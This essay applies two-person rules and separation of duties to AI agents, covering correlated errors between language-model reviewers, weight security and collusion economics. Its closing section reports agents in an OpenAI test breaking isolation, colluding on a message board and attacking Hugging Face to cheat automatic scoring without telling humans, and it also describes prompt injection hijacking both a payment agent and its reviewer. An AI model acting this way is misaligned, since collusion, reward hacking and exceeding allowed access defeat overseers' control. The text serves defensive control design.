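If a lock requires two particular keys, losing either one keeps everybody out. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed a way to avoid this problem by splitting a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. In an example of Pedersen's, a secret is split into twenty shares, and any eight recover it while seven reveal nothing.

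Suppose a company wants any two of its three directors, Ana, Ben and Cleo, to be able to open a safe. The secret that opens it is the number 5. The calculations use only the numbers 0 to 10 and wrap around to 0 after 10, so 10 + 3 = 2.

1. The company picks a random step between 0 and 10. Say it is 8.
2. It adds the step to the secret once to make Ana's share. 5 + 8 is 13, which is 2 on this clock.
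3. It adds the step again for Ben, who gets 10, and once more for Cleo, who gets 7.
4. It destroys its own record of the secret and the step.

If Ana and Ben meet, they know that one step leads from 2 to 10, so the step is 8. Going back one step from Ana's 2 gives −6, which is 5 on the clock. Ben and Cleo know that one step leads from 10 to 7, so they also find a step of 8, and going back two steps from Ben's 10 gives them 5. Ana and Cleo are two steps apart, and 8 is the only number that leads from 2 to 7 when added twice, so they get 5 as well.

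On her own, Ana knows only that her share is 2. A secret of 5 and a step of 8 would produce that share, but so would 4 and 9, or 3 and 10. Each possible secret has exactly one step that leads to 2, and the company chose the step at random, so Ana has learned nothing about the secret. Cutting a code in half is weaker, because each holder knows half of it.

In general, with *s* as the secret and *a* as the random step, the share numbered *x* is

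*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* (mod *p*)

where *p* is a prime number, 11 here and enormous in real use. This is the equation of a straight line, and two points are enough to fix a line. If the company wanted to require three directors, it would add a random multiple of *x*², because fixing that curve takes three points.

Choosing *k* and *n* means trading access against safety. If each director is unreachable one day in ten, independently of the others, a safe that needs both of its two directors can't be opened on 19% of days. If any two of three directors can open it, that falls to 2.8%. But for a thief with a one-in-ten chance of stealing each share, the third share raises the chance of stealing enough to open the safe from 1% to 2.8%.

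A scheme of this kind protects part of the internet's address system. Computers look up the numerical address behind a name such as a company's website, and digital signatures let them check that the answer is genuine. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the address system, splits a recovery key for the top of the signature system into shares. Pedersen reports that it chose at least 21 "trusted community representatives", deliberately from around the world, and put shares on smartcards for the recovery shareholders. Five shareholders must come together to rebuild the key. Other smartcards lie in safes in the room where ICANN holds its formal key ceremonies. To enter, visitors need a card, a fingerprint or similar physical feature, and something they know.

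Shamir's method protects a secret only while it is split into shares. Once enough holders combine their shares, the whole secret exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy it.

Software can also require two people to do the same work instead of sharing a key. Pedersen describes a system by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh in which two administrators each make a change to their own clone of a computer system, and the change takes effect only if the two versions match. When the researchers asked users to plant a backdoor, each user chose a different method or place, so the system caught them all. But those users were working separately. Two administrators who had agreed on a method would have produced matching changes, and two copies of one AI model might do so without agreeing.

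### The second person in the cockpit

Airlines tried the two-person rule in cockpits, which already had two pilots, because one pilot could be left alone when the other stepped out. EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed on 31 October 1999, killing more than 200 people. By Pedersen's account, a pilot whom the airline had recently reprimanded appears to have waited for a senior colleague to leave the cockpit, sent a younger one out, and put the plane into a dive.

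In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings, did much the same on a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. When the captain went to the toilet, Lubitz locked him out and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing everyone on board. Airlines had strengthened their cockpit doors to keep attackers out after the hijackings of 11 September 2001, and a pilot inside could override the code that crew members used to enter, so Lubitz was able to keep sole control of the plane.

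American airlines already kept a second person in the cockpit, though the regulator did not require it. Within days of the crash, Canada made this compulsory, and the US Federal Aviation Administration soon followed. When one of two pilots leaves, another qualified person must now come in, lock the door and stay until the pilot returns. The European regulator recommended a similar practice, and most European airlines adopted it.

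The European Cockpit Association, which represented 38,000 pilots, argued in 2016 that the rule brought new risks into the cockpit. The second person would often be a cabin crew member who could not fly the plane and had perhaps gone through less stringent checks than a pilot. In a survey by the European regulator, many pilots replied that the rule "introduces more risks than it mitigates". Late that year the regulator proposed letting each airline decide, along with psychological assessment of pilots before they began flying passengers.

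The Americans kept their requirement, and Pedersen thinks the Europeans left a gap. Lufthansa, the parent company of Germanwings, had recorded Lubitz as "100 percent fit", which is a reason not to rely on assessment alone. But the pilots also had a point. A flight attendant would fail the Air Force's test, since she might not recognise a wrong setting on the controls. She can help most by letting the captain back in, provided the other pilot does not overpower her. An airline has to weigh that benefit against the chance that one of the many attendants who take a turn in the cockpit is herself dangerous. Neither side had figures for that comparison, and 86% of those who answered the survey were pilots, the people the rule was meant to guard against.

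Adding a checker for an AI agent also gives another party access. If a company has a second AI system approve payments and also lets it send them, that system could steal money on its own. The checker should be able to stop an act but not perform it alone.

### Two people for a model's weights

A trained AI model is largely a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model outside its developer's control, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Moving the weights is therefore a natural candidate for a two-person rule.

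NIST's catalogue covers this in control AC-3(2), dual authorisation, which requires an organisation to enforce approval by two authorised people for whichever commands or actions it chooses. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and considering the risk of delay where public safety needs an immediate response. Unlike the Air Force's rule, AC-3(2) does not require either person to be able to recognise a wrong act.

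*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-person rule to AI developers. The draft is for developers that want to withstand the most capable state hackers, a level of protection called Security Level 5. It emphasises operations that involve the most sensitive models or the cryptographic keys protecting them. At least one of the two people who authorise an operation on the weights must be a custodian with the highest of five levels of clearance. Vetting at that level includes interviews with the candidate and references, so the role is plainly meant for a human. The developer should enforce the rule technically, by splitting a key or using software that waits for several approvals.

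The draft also extends the no-lone zone to the data centre. Two authorised people must be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected network, and anyone without the top clearance needs a constant escort.

Thiergart and colleagues regard a misaligned model as "a distinct form of insider threat", since it might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. They expect defences against foreign spies to cover much of this danger, and their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. A developer that relies on the draft must therefore work out for itself how well a rule written for people restrains an agent.

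### Whether a human's key can hold an agent

Two launch keys set far apart prevent one person from launching alone because nobody can be in both places at once. Distance doesn't limit an AI agent, which can run on many machines and, if it has both passwords, enter them in the same second.

A key held by a human can restrict an AI agent at least as firmly as it restricts a person. Software cannot press a button on a device with no network connection unless someone connects it to a robot that can, and it cannot work out one Shamir share from another, because neither contains any information about the other. If decrypting the weights takes two shares and a human holds one of them, the agent cannot do it alone, however capable it is.

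The human has to keep the key away from the agent, though. The thieves on the Folkestone railway found the second key in a cupboard, and an agent with access to a company's files might find one in an old message or a settings file. The two shares should never both be on a machine that the agent controls. Each approval should cover one stated act, as in Jing's experiment. Otherwise, a human who unlocks the weights for a routine test may have unlocked them for everything. No lock can prevent the human from being deceived or pressured into using the key.

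A more serious problem is that the agent may be able to bypass the approval step. A developer has to load a model's weights into memory to run it. If two people must approve the "export" command but an agent can reach the running copy, the weights are still exposed.

The introductory calculation assumed that there was no such route. Let *r* be the chance that an agent attempting harm finds one, and suppose that it faces the human reviewer only when it does not. With *p* as the chance of an attempt and *q* as the chance that the reviewer approves it, the probability of harm becomes

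*p* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *q*)

With the earlier figures of 1 in 100 for *p* and 1 in 10 for *q*, a 50% chance of finding another route raises the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 5.5 in 1,000. A reviewer who never makes a mistake would lower it only to 5 in 1,000, while halving the chance of finding another route would lower it to about 3.3 in 1,000. In this case, the developer should spend money on closing routes before training better reviewers.

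Thiergart and colleagues try to close these gaps by restricting access to the weights and the code that runs near them. In their design, the network has no outside connections. Only tested and signed code may run in the enclaves that hold the weights, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments devised by AI models run in separate, confined environments. The chips should keep the weights encrypted except inside the processor itself. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current chips fall short and cannot stop someone from combining several individually authorised operations to leak data. A human who approves such operations one at a time could therefore approve a theft without noticing it.

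The last barrier, meant to hold even if the other measures fail, is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers have to leave on encrypted physical media. If the weights filled one terabyte, copying them out at a megabyte a second would take less than twelve days. At ten kilobytes a second, it would take more than three years, which would give the developer time to notice. The limit works because the weights are so large, whereas a stolen password would get through the same connection in a fraction of a second.

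## Choosing a second party that does not fail together with the first

A second keyholder protects a vault only if whatever compromises the first does not also compromise the second. In December 2004 a gang stole £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast by coercing both of the officials it needed.

Pedersen describes how the gang did it. On the night of Sunday 19 December, three men came to the home of Chris Ward, one of the two officials. Two of them held his family, and the third drove him to the house of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan, where other gang members had got in by posing as police officers. They took McMullan's wife away, hinted that they would murder Ward's family, and told the two men what to do. Both went to work on Monday as usual. After their colleagues left at six, they let the gang in, and the robbers spent two hours taking the money. Ward later faced a charge of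 helping the gang willingly. He denied it, and a court acquitted him, as Bunn and Sagan (2014) note in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a survey of past security failures for managers of nuclear sites.

One gang could threaten both men's families on the same night. The Brink's-Mat robbers also needed only one source to reach both guards, an employee who named them and gave the gang a front-door key and information about the alarm. These are correlated failures, in which two parties fail together more often than they would by chance.

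Some organisations try to keep the second person out of an attacker's reach. Pedersen reports that a security consultant advises credit unions to have one employee enter the branch alone in the morning while a colleague watches from outside, with a phone line open between them. The colleague goes in only after the first employee has come back out and signalled the all-clear. A robber waiting inside catches only one of the two people he needs to open the vault, and the other can call the police. This routine would not have prevented the Northern Bank robbery, because the gang went to the officials' homes.

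### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a bad act with probability *m*, and the act goes ahead only if both miss it. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *m*². Otherwise, that probability also depends on the correlation between their misses, *ρ*, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the reviewers always miss the same acts.

To include the correlation, give each reviewer a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has an average of *m* and a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). The two scores multiply to 1 only when both reviewers miss, so the average of that product is the chance of a joint miss. By definition, the correlation is

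*ρ* = (chance that both miss − *m*²) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

and rearranging gives

chance that both miss = *m*² + *ρ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad acts and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of bad acts. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. At a correlation of 1, both miss 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

If a human who misses 30% of bad acts replaces the second reviewer, and her misses are independent of the first reviewer's, both will miss 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, of bad acts. This pair misses fewer bad acts than two reviewers who each miss 10% and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5, even though the human is three times as likely to miss an act as the reviewer she replaced.

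The human could be much worse at catching bad acts and still be the better choice. Once the first reviewer has missed a bad act, the chance that the second misses it too is *m* + *ρ*(1 − *m*), or 55% in this example, so an independent human who misses fewer than 55% of bad acts is better.

The advantage depends heavily on the human really being independent. When two reviewers have different miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂, the formula becomes

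chance that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

With the human who misses 30%, a correlation of only 0.18 raises joint misses from 3% to 5.5%, which eliminates her advantage. A correlation of that size is plausible because some bad acts are hard for anyone to spot.

### Loyalty is shared between copies

The same reasoning applies to loyalty. Say a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is misaligned, and has a second copy review everything the first does. The copies have the same trained network, so either both are misaligned or neither is. If a misaligned reviewer approves whatever a misaligned agent attempts, the risk is still 5%, and would be even with a hundred copies. If the developer could find a reviewer with an independent 5% chance of being misaligned, the chance that both were misaligned would be 0.25%.

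A second copy of the same model can still be useful for quality control. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so one copy may catch a mistake that another happened to make. But a copy gives no protection if the model itself is disloyal.

A loyal human does not share the model's aims, so the agent has to deceive her. Suppose that a misaligned agent makes one harmful attempt, and that it succeeds only if it deceives the human:

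| Chance that the agent deceives the human | Remaining risk of harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

A human whom the agent can always deceive is no better as a check than a second copy of the agent. Misleading displays and inattention both lower the human's rank in this table, and a more capable agent is likely to do the same.

The table also assumes that a failed attempt is the last one. If the human refuses a payment but lets the agent keep trying, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time. This raises the remaining risk from 0.5% to about 3.3%. An agent caught in a harmful attempt should lose its access while someone investigates.

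Adding a second human helps less if both hear the same false story, as Kerviel's assistant and the middle office did.

### Pairing people who differ

Casinos assume that some employees will steal. Their usual safeguard is dual concurrence, which Pedersen describes from a 2013 study by Matthew Bunn and Kathryn Glynn. Two people from different departments must agree before anyone enters or leaves the vault or moves cash or chips, and both must sign for the count. People from unrelated departments, often a cashier and a member of the state's gaming commission, also watch the count.

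Two cashiers on one shift probably have the same manager, who could pressure both to hide a shortage. The manager would have less influence over someone in another department and very little over a state official. This is a sensible reason for the rule, although Pedersen gives no figures on how much theft it prevents.

Choosing two people from different departments does not protect against force. In 1997, an armed man robbed two guards who were moving money together at Caesars Palace in Las Vegas. In 2007, a security technician with money problems forced his way into the vault of a California casino, restrained four employees and left with more than $1 million. A department can also be separate in name only, as it was for Société Générale's trading assistants.

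Potter, Bellovin and Nieh used the differences between people in another way in *Two-Person Control Administration*. Their system, ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), required two administrators' changes to match, and so caught every test backdoor. They designed it to catch honest mistakes as well as sabotage.

The second administrator only has to do her own work honestly. Her colleague's backdoor will then have no counterpart in her copy, even if she would not have recognised or suspected it. This avoids one of the hardest requirements for a checker, knowing enough to spot a well-disguised attack. The drawback is that two people have to do every job, which is expensive with human staff but could be cheap with AI agents.

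An honest mistake gets through ISE-T only if both administrators make the same one. Suppose each gets 10% of changes wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so both are wrong on 5.5% of changes. If they make the same mistake in a fifth of those cases, 1.1% of changes go through with an error. Independence here depends on whether the administrators make the same mistakes, as well as whether they err on the same changes.

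### When another guard makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed more security forces to its nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add still more. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists the three mechanisms that Sagan proposed:

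- Common-mode error, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. An added guard may himself be the fault.
- Social shirking, in which each guard relaxes because the others are watching.
- Overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take bigger risks.

Suppose each guard has a 1 in 100 chance of being willing to help thieves, and any guard can let them in. A site with five guards then has a 4.9% chance of employing at least one such guard, and a site with twenty has an 18% chance.

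In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities, though that figure means little without knowing what share of the staff were guards. Bunn and Sagan also describe the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. In June 1984 her government attacked Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. She received death threats, and her security service sent extra personnel to her residence to stop an attack from outside. On 31 October two of her Sikh bodyguards, one long-serving and one recently added, killed her. They had conspired, apparently over the assault on the temple, so a single event may have turned both of them.

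Social shirking can make two reviewers less reliable than one, even when both are loyal. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of bad acts. If adding a second reviewer leads each to relax and miss 35%, the pair will together miss about 12%, even if their misses are independent. The organisation would be safer with one reviewer who knows that nobody else will check.

Sagan's paper drew conflicting replies. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought that redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to nuclear security, and recommended a risk-based approach. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards should not be treated like spare machine parts that have no effect on one another. He thought the problem affected almost any decision about how many people to assign to a task on which safety or security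 depends.

Ghaffarzadegan later simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that adding guards could backfire, but whether it does at a real site depends on how the guards there behave.

Much of the danger from common-mode error arises because each new guard can do harm alone. A second person who can block an act but not perform it does not add that danger. Social shirking is harder to avoid, since two people who must both approve an act can each rely on the other to check it properly.

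### How often language models make the same mistakes

A company that wants one AI agent to check another will probably try to avoid using two copies of the same model. It might choose a model from a different developer, much as a casino chooses a second person from a different department. Several research groups have measured how much the mistakes of different models overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions, usually with ten options, pairs agreed on 42% of their shared errors, against 13% for random choice. Two models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying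 design. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even when they shared neither.

That is a problem for an ISE-T system run by AI models. If both models are wrong on the same 5.5% of changes and make the same mistake in 60% of those cases, 3.3% of all changes go through with an error, three times as many as in the earlier example. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the problem because they offer only a few wrong answers.

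*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, correcting for how often accurate models agree because both are right. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A reviewer with this bias is most lenient toward the agents whose errors it is most likely to miss. For example, one large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test.

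Those models are now old, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a similar pattern in newer ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and the models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. When the researchers paired leading models with small models that anyone can download, the average correlation was only 0.07.

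These figures make it possible to compare two pairs of judges, using the formula for joint misses:

| Pair of judges | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models, each wrong 8% of the time | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| One leading model and one small model that is wrong 34% of the time | 3.6% | 35% |

The small model is a poor judge, but the pair that includes it lets fewer errors through. The drawback is that someone has to settle the cases on which the judges disagree (last column). With the small model, these make up more than a third of all cases, and the small model is wrong in most of them.

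Some of the overlap between the leading models' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two judges who both choose the right answer will appear to have made the same mistake. Suppose that the key marks the wrong response as better in 4% of pairs, and that each judge really errs 4% of the time, independently. Each would appear to be wrong about 8% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.46. The small models could have a low correlation even with the same faulty key, because they make so many errors of their own. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the answers hardly affected the correlation among their small models. This doesn't rule out a larger effect on the leading models, which make so few mistakes that a handful of errors in the key could account for many of them.

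### Whether another developer's model is different enough

Switching developers seems to reduce shared errors only a little. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, while three of Google's Gemini models had a correlation of 0.40 with one another. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers on a mixture of fairly easy questions and found a correlation of 0.53 within a developer's family and 0.46 between families. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad acts, choosing them from different families would reduce the share of bad acts that both miss from 5.8% to 5.1%. On a harder test, the correlation was 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them.

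*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, suggests why using models from different developers does so little to prevent shared failures. Companies train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and measure progress on the same tests. The paper also cites an experiment in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. In that experiment, the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the instructions.

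Some pairs look much more independent than others. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 over 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. Claude and Gemini were also the two best performers, which goes against the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. Sixty-two tasks are too few for a company to assume that the result would hold for its own work, but the result is a reason to test particular pairs instead of relying on an average.

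*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the opposite for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. A fair comparison would test people and models on the same questions.

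Adding more models doesn't help with problems that all of them get wrong. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have produced a correct one. Calculations from the correlations between pairs of models predicted a little over 2%. The true rate might be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a wrong answer key would inflate the measured rate here too, but the result suggests that measuring models two at a time can miss failures common to all of them.

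How well a group of reviewers catches errors also depends on how the organisation combines their judgements. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote overrules a lone dissenter, whereas a rule that any reviewer can block an action lets that one objection stop it. However, such a rule also lets the least reliable reviewer hold up honest work without limit.

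*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) says the assumptions behind multi-party authorisation "do not work for AI agents". The research agenda, whose contributors work at RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations, argues that requiring several people to approve an act works because they know different things and make relatively unrelated errors. AI agents trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots, and the same malicious input may fool them all. The agenda advises against making agents' review of one another a primary safeguard. It recommends human review, limits enforced by hardware, or formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software cannot do certain things.

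For ordinary mistakes, this claim is stronger than the measurements support. At a correlation of 0.56, a second leading model would still catch about 40% of the first one's errors. That is much worse than an independent reviewer would do, but it may be worth having when a second review costs a few pence. Gekker and colleagues say only that agents provide "weaker security guarantees" than separate humans. Their description of people is also generous, since human reviewers can share a manager or be victims of the same gang.

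Their point about malicious input is harder to answer. An outsider who hides instructions in a supplier's email can hijack both the agent that prepares a payment and the agent that reviews it, if both read the email and the same trick works on both. The outsider then controls both parties, as the Northern Bank gang did. A company could copy the credit unions' use of a watcher by keeping its reviewer away from the email and showing it only the proposed payment and the supplier's stored details. This would make the reviewer harder to hijack, but would also give it less information for judging whether the payment was justified.

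The greatest uncertainty is whether models from different developers tend to be misaligned together. None of these studies measured this, and a model's mistakes on test questions are little evidence of what it would do if it had aims of its own. Suppose that two developers' models each have a 5% chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, the chance that both models are misaligned is 0.25%. If the correlation is 0.4, about the same as for the leading models' errors, it is 2.2%. A flaw in a training method that the whole industry uses could push it close to 5%, and using a second developer's model would then protect the company little more than using a second copy of the first.

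## Keeping the parties from colluding

Two dishonest employees who guard the same vault can rob it together only if each learns that the other is willing, and finding out is risky. A clerk who suggests a theft to a colleague can't take the suggestion back if she objects. If she agrees, he has to share the money, and she could still go to the police years later.

These risks help explain why two-person checks work among people who barely know one another. *Behavioral Hypotheses of Internal Control* (Carmichael, 1970) sets out the assumptions about human behaviour behind companies' internal checks. One is that staff act independently, which designers had to assume because accountants commonly held that internal control fails when staff collude.

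Carmichael doubted that the traditional assumptions fitted real organisations. He observed that accountants pictured the workplace much as it was officially structured. An invoice clerk and the colleague who checks his work officially hold separate posts, but they may also be old friends who have covered for each other before. Carmichael did not claim to have disproved the assumptions, but he thought they were doubtful enough to justify looking for better ones.

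### The price of a colleague's silence

Suppose a payments clerk can steal £100,000 if the colleague who checks his work keeps quiet, and he offers her half. There is a 20% chance that the firm will discover the theft later, which would cost each of them £150,000. Her expected loss is therefore £30,000, so she gains £20,000 on average if she accepts and nothing if she refuses but keeps quiet.

The clerk first has to decide whether to ask her. He also gains £20,000 on average if she accepts, but he loses £150,000 if she reports him. If those are the only two possibilities, asking pays only when the chance that she reports him is below about 12% (20 ÷ 170). He would have to guess that chance for a stranger, but he might be almost certain that his cousin wouldn't report him.

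If the firm pays £30,000 to anyone who reports such a proposal, she does better by reporting the clerk than by taking half the money. He can raise his offer, but at £70,000 she gains £40,000 on average and he gains nothing. A reward above £40,000 therefore beats any offer he can afford to make.

In general, let *G* be the money they could steal, *E* the expected loss to each person involved, and *R* the reward. The bargain fails if

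*R* > *G* − 2*E*

The firm can break the bargain by raising the reward, making discovery more likely, or limiting how much any one pair can steal. It can also keep the reward available after the theft and promise not to punish whoever comes forward first, so that each thief has to worry that the other will claim it.

Rewards can also tempt people to make false accusations. Two friends might stage a proposal to collude and split the reward, although that makes no sense if the one who "proposed" it loses more than £40,000. The firm should therefore want evidence beyond the informer's word, such as the altered invoice.

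Many organisations in effect penalise staff for reporting colleagues. In CISAC's *Insider Threats*, a recorded panel discussion at Stanford University, Matthew Bunn described a worker who processed highly enriched uranium at Y-12, a nuclear facility in Tennessee. The worker reported that a colleague with rare skills was acting strangely, and the site kept the colleague away from the uranium for a couple of weeks while it investigated. The worker's boss then complained that he had put their work weeks behind. Bunn guessed that the worker would never report anyone again. If managers' ill will is as bad for the checker in the example as losing £10,000, the firm has to raise its reward for reporting from £40,000 to £50,000 to offset it.

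Adding a second checker makes the bargain much harder to strike, provided that each checker can see the theft and report it. Three people now face an expected loss of £30,000 each, which leaves only £10,000 of the £100,000 to share out as profit. A reward of just over £5,000 for either checker is enough to spoil any split. With *n* checkers the condition becomes

*R* > (*G* − (*n* + 1)*E*) / *n*

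With three checkers the right-hand side is negative, so the theft isn't worth the risk even without a reward. The clerk also has to approach more people. If each checker has a 10% chance of reporting him, there is a 19% chance that at least one of two will.

An employer who adds a checker must pay her wages and also risks that the people she checks will bribe her to stay silent. *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure* models this trade-off mathematically and concludes that when employees can collude fairly easily, introducing a check can leave the employer and staff worse off in total, even if it raises output. Under some conditions, the employer does best to hold the check in reserve as a threat. That may suit a firm worried about padded expenses, but it is a poor approach to irreversible acts, because the first offence may do the serious harm.

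### How often insiders work together

The people who protect nuclear material have tended to treat collusion as unlikely. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Most of the experts rated a single insider as a highly credible threat. None gave that rating to several insiders working together, and only a few called it even "somewhat credible".

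In practice, insiders do sometimes collude. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider crimes in which about 10% were conspiracies. They also describe a group of insiders who tried in 1998 to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb, from one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities. The Russian security service said it had stopped them.

Bunn told the CISAC audience about a study with a much higher figure. Sandia researchers examined multimillion-dollar heists from heavily guarded sites that held no nuclear material, and found that more of them involved several insiders than involved only one.

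Both findings can be right. An employee who can steal alone has no reason to recruit anyone. At a heavily guarded site, a lone insider will often fail, so successful heists are more likely to involve a group. Neither figure measures how often a two-person check fails, because nobody counts the thefts that employees abandon rather than ask a colleague to help.

The murder of Indira Gandhi shows how conspirators can overcome the difficulty of finding a partner. After the assault on the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. According to Scott Sagan's account on the CISAC panel, a newly added guard was a cousin of her favourite guard, Beant Singh, and the two men arranged to serve on the same detail.

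The cousins did not have to find out whether a stranger would collude, and they had some influence over who stood guard with whom. An organisation cannot do much about family ties without asking staff about their relatives, but it can stop staff from choosing their partners.

### Making accomplices harder to find

A firm can make collusion harder by choosing the checker at random after the clerk has submitted the payment. Suppose there are twenty possible checkers. To have a 50% chance that the checker is an accomplice, the clerk must recruit ten of them in advance. If each of the ten independently has a 10% chance of reporting him, there is a 65% chance that at least one does.

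Regular rotation is weaker. If twenty guards work in pairs and the site reshuffles the pairs at random before every shift, two accomplices have a 1 in 19 chance of being paired on any given shift and a better than even chance of being paired at least once within thirteen shifts. If they need only one night together, rotation only delays them. It works better against a fraud that both parties have to cover up month after month, since a new partner may notice what the old one agreed to ignore. Rotation also lets guards get to know all their colleagues, which helps a dishonest guard find the one most likely to collude.

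Restricting contact also makes collusion harder to propose. If a reviewer does not know whose payment she is checking, that person cannot easily offer her a deal. Separate reporting lines help in a similar way, as in casinos that pair people from different departments.

None of this does much good if staff don't report the problems they see. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. At work he called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but Bunn and Sagan write that apparently none of those union members reported his remarks. An organisation that wants such reports needs to receive them outside the suspect's team and keep the informer's name secret. It also has to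 accept delays when the suspect is the only person who can do a job.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

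Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol.

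Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not produce the required result. They looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring instead. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

These agents do not seem to have been deterred by the risk of proposing something improper. The agent that set up the main message board began with a request for help, and 53 agents posted there within three hours. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Many stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

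The agents did not insist on a share of the benefits either. Some gave up their own chance of a passing score to run experiments that could help only the others. When one of them hesitated, another urged it to honour its commitment because the results would "save hundreds". Many of these volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves or were close to the end of their runs, so they had little to lose. An employee who has already been sacked is easy to recruit for the same reason. When the investigators used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, it marked 97 as interested in the scoring and 21 as interested in helping their peers or the group.

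No agent informed a human. A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board, where they reached the agents involved in the misconduct.

One agent, however, refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A third objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the email was never sent. But these informal vetoes were unreliable. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier proposal, then went ahead.

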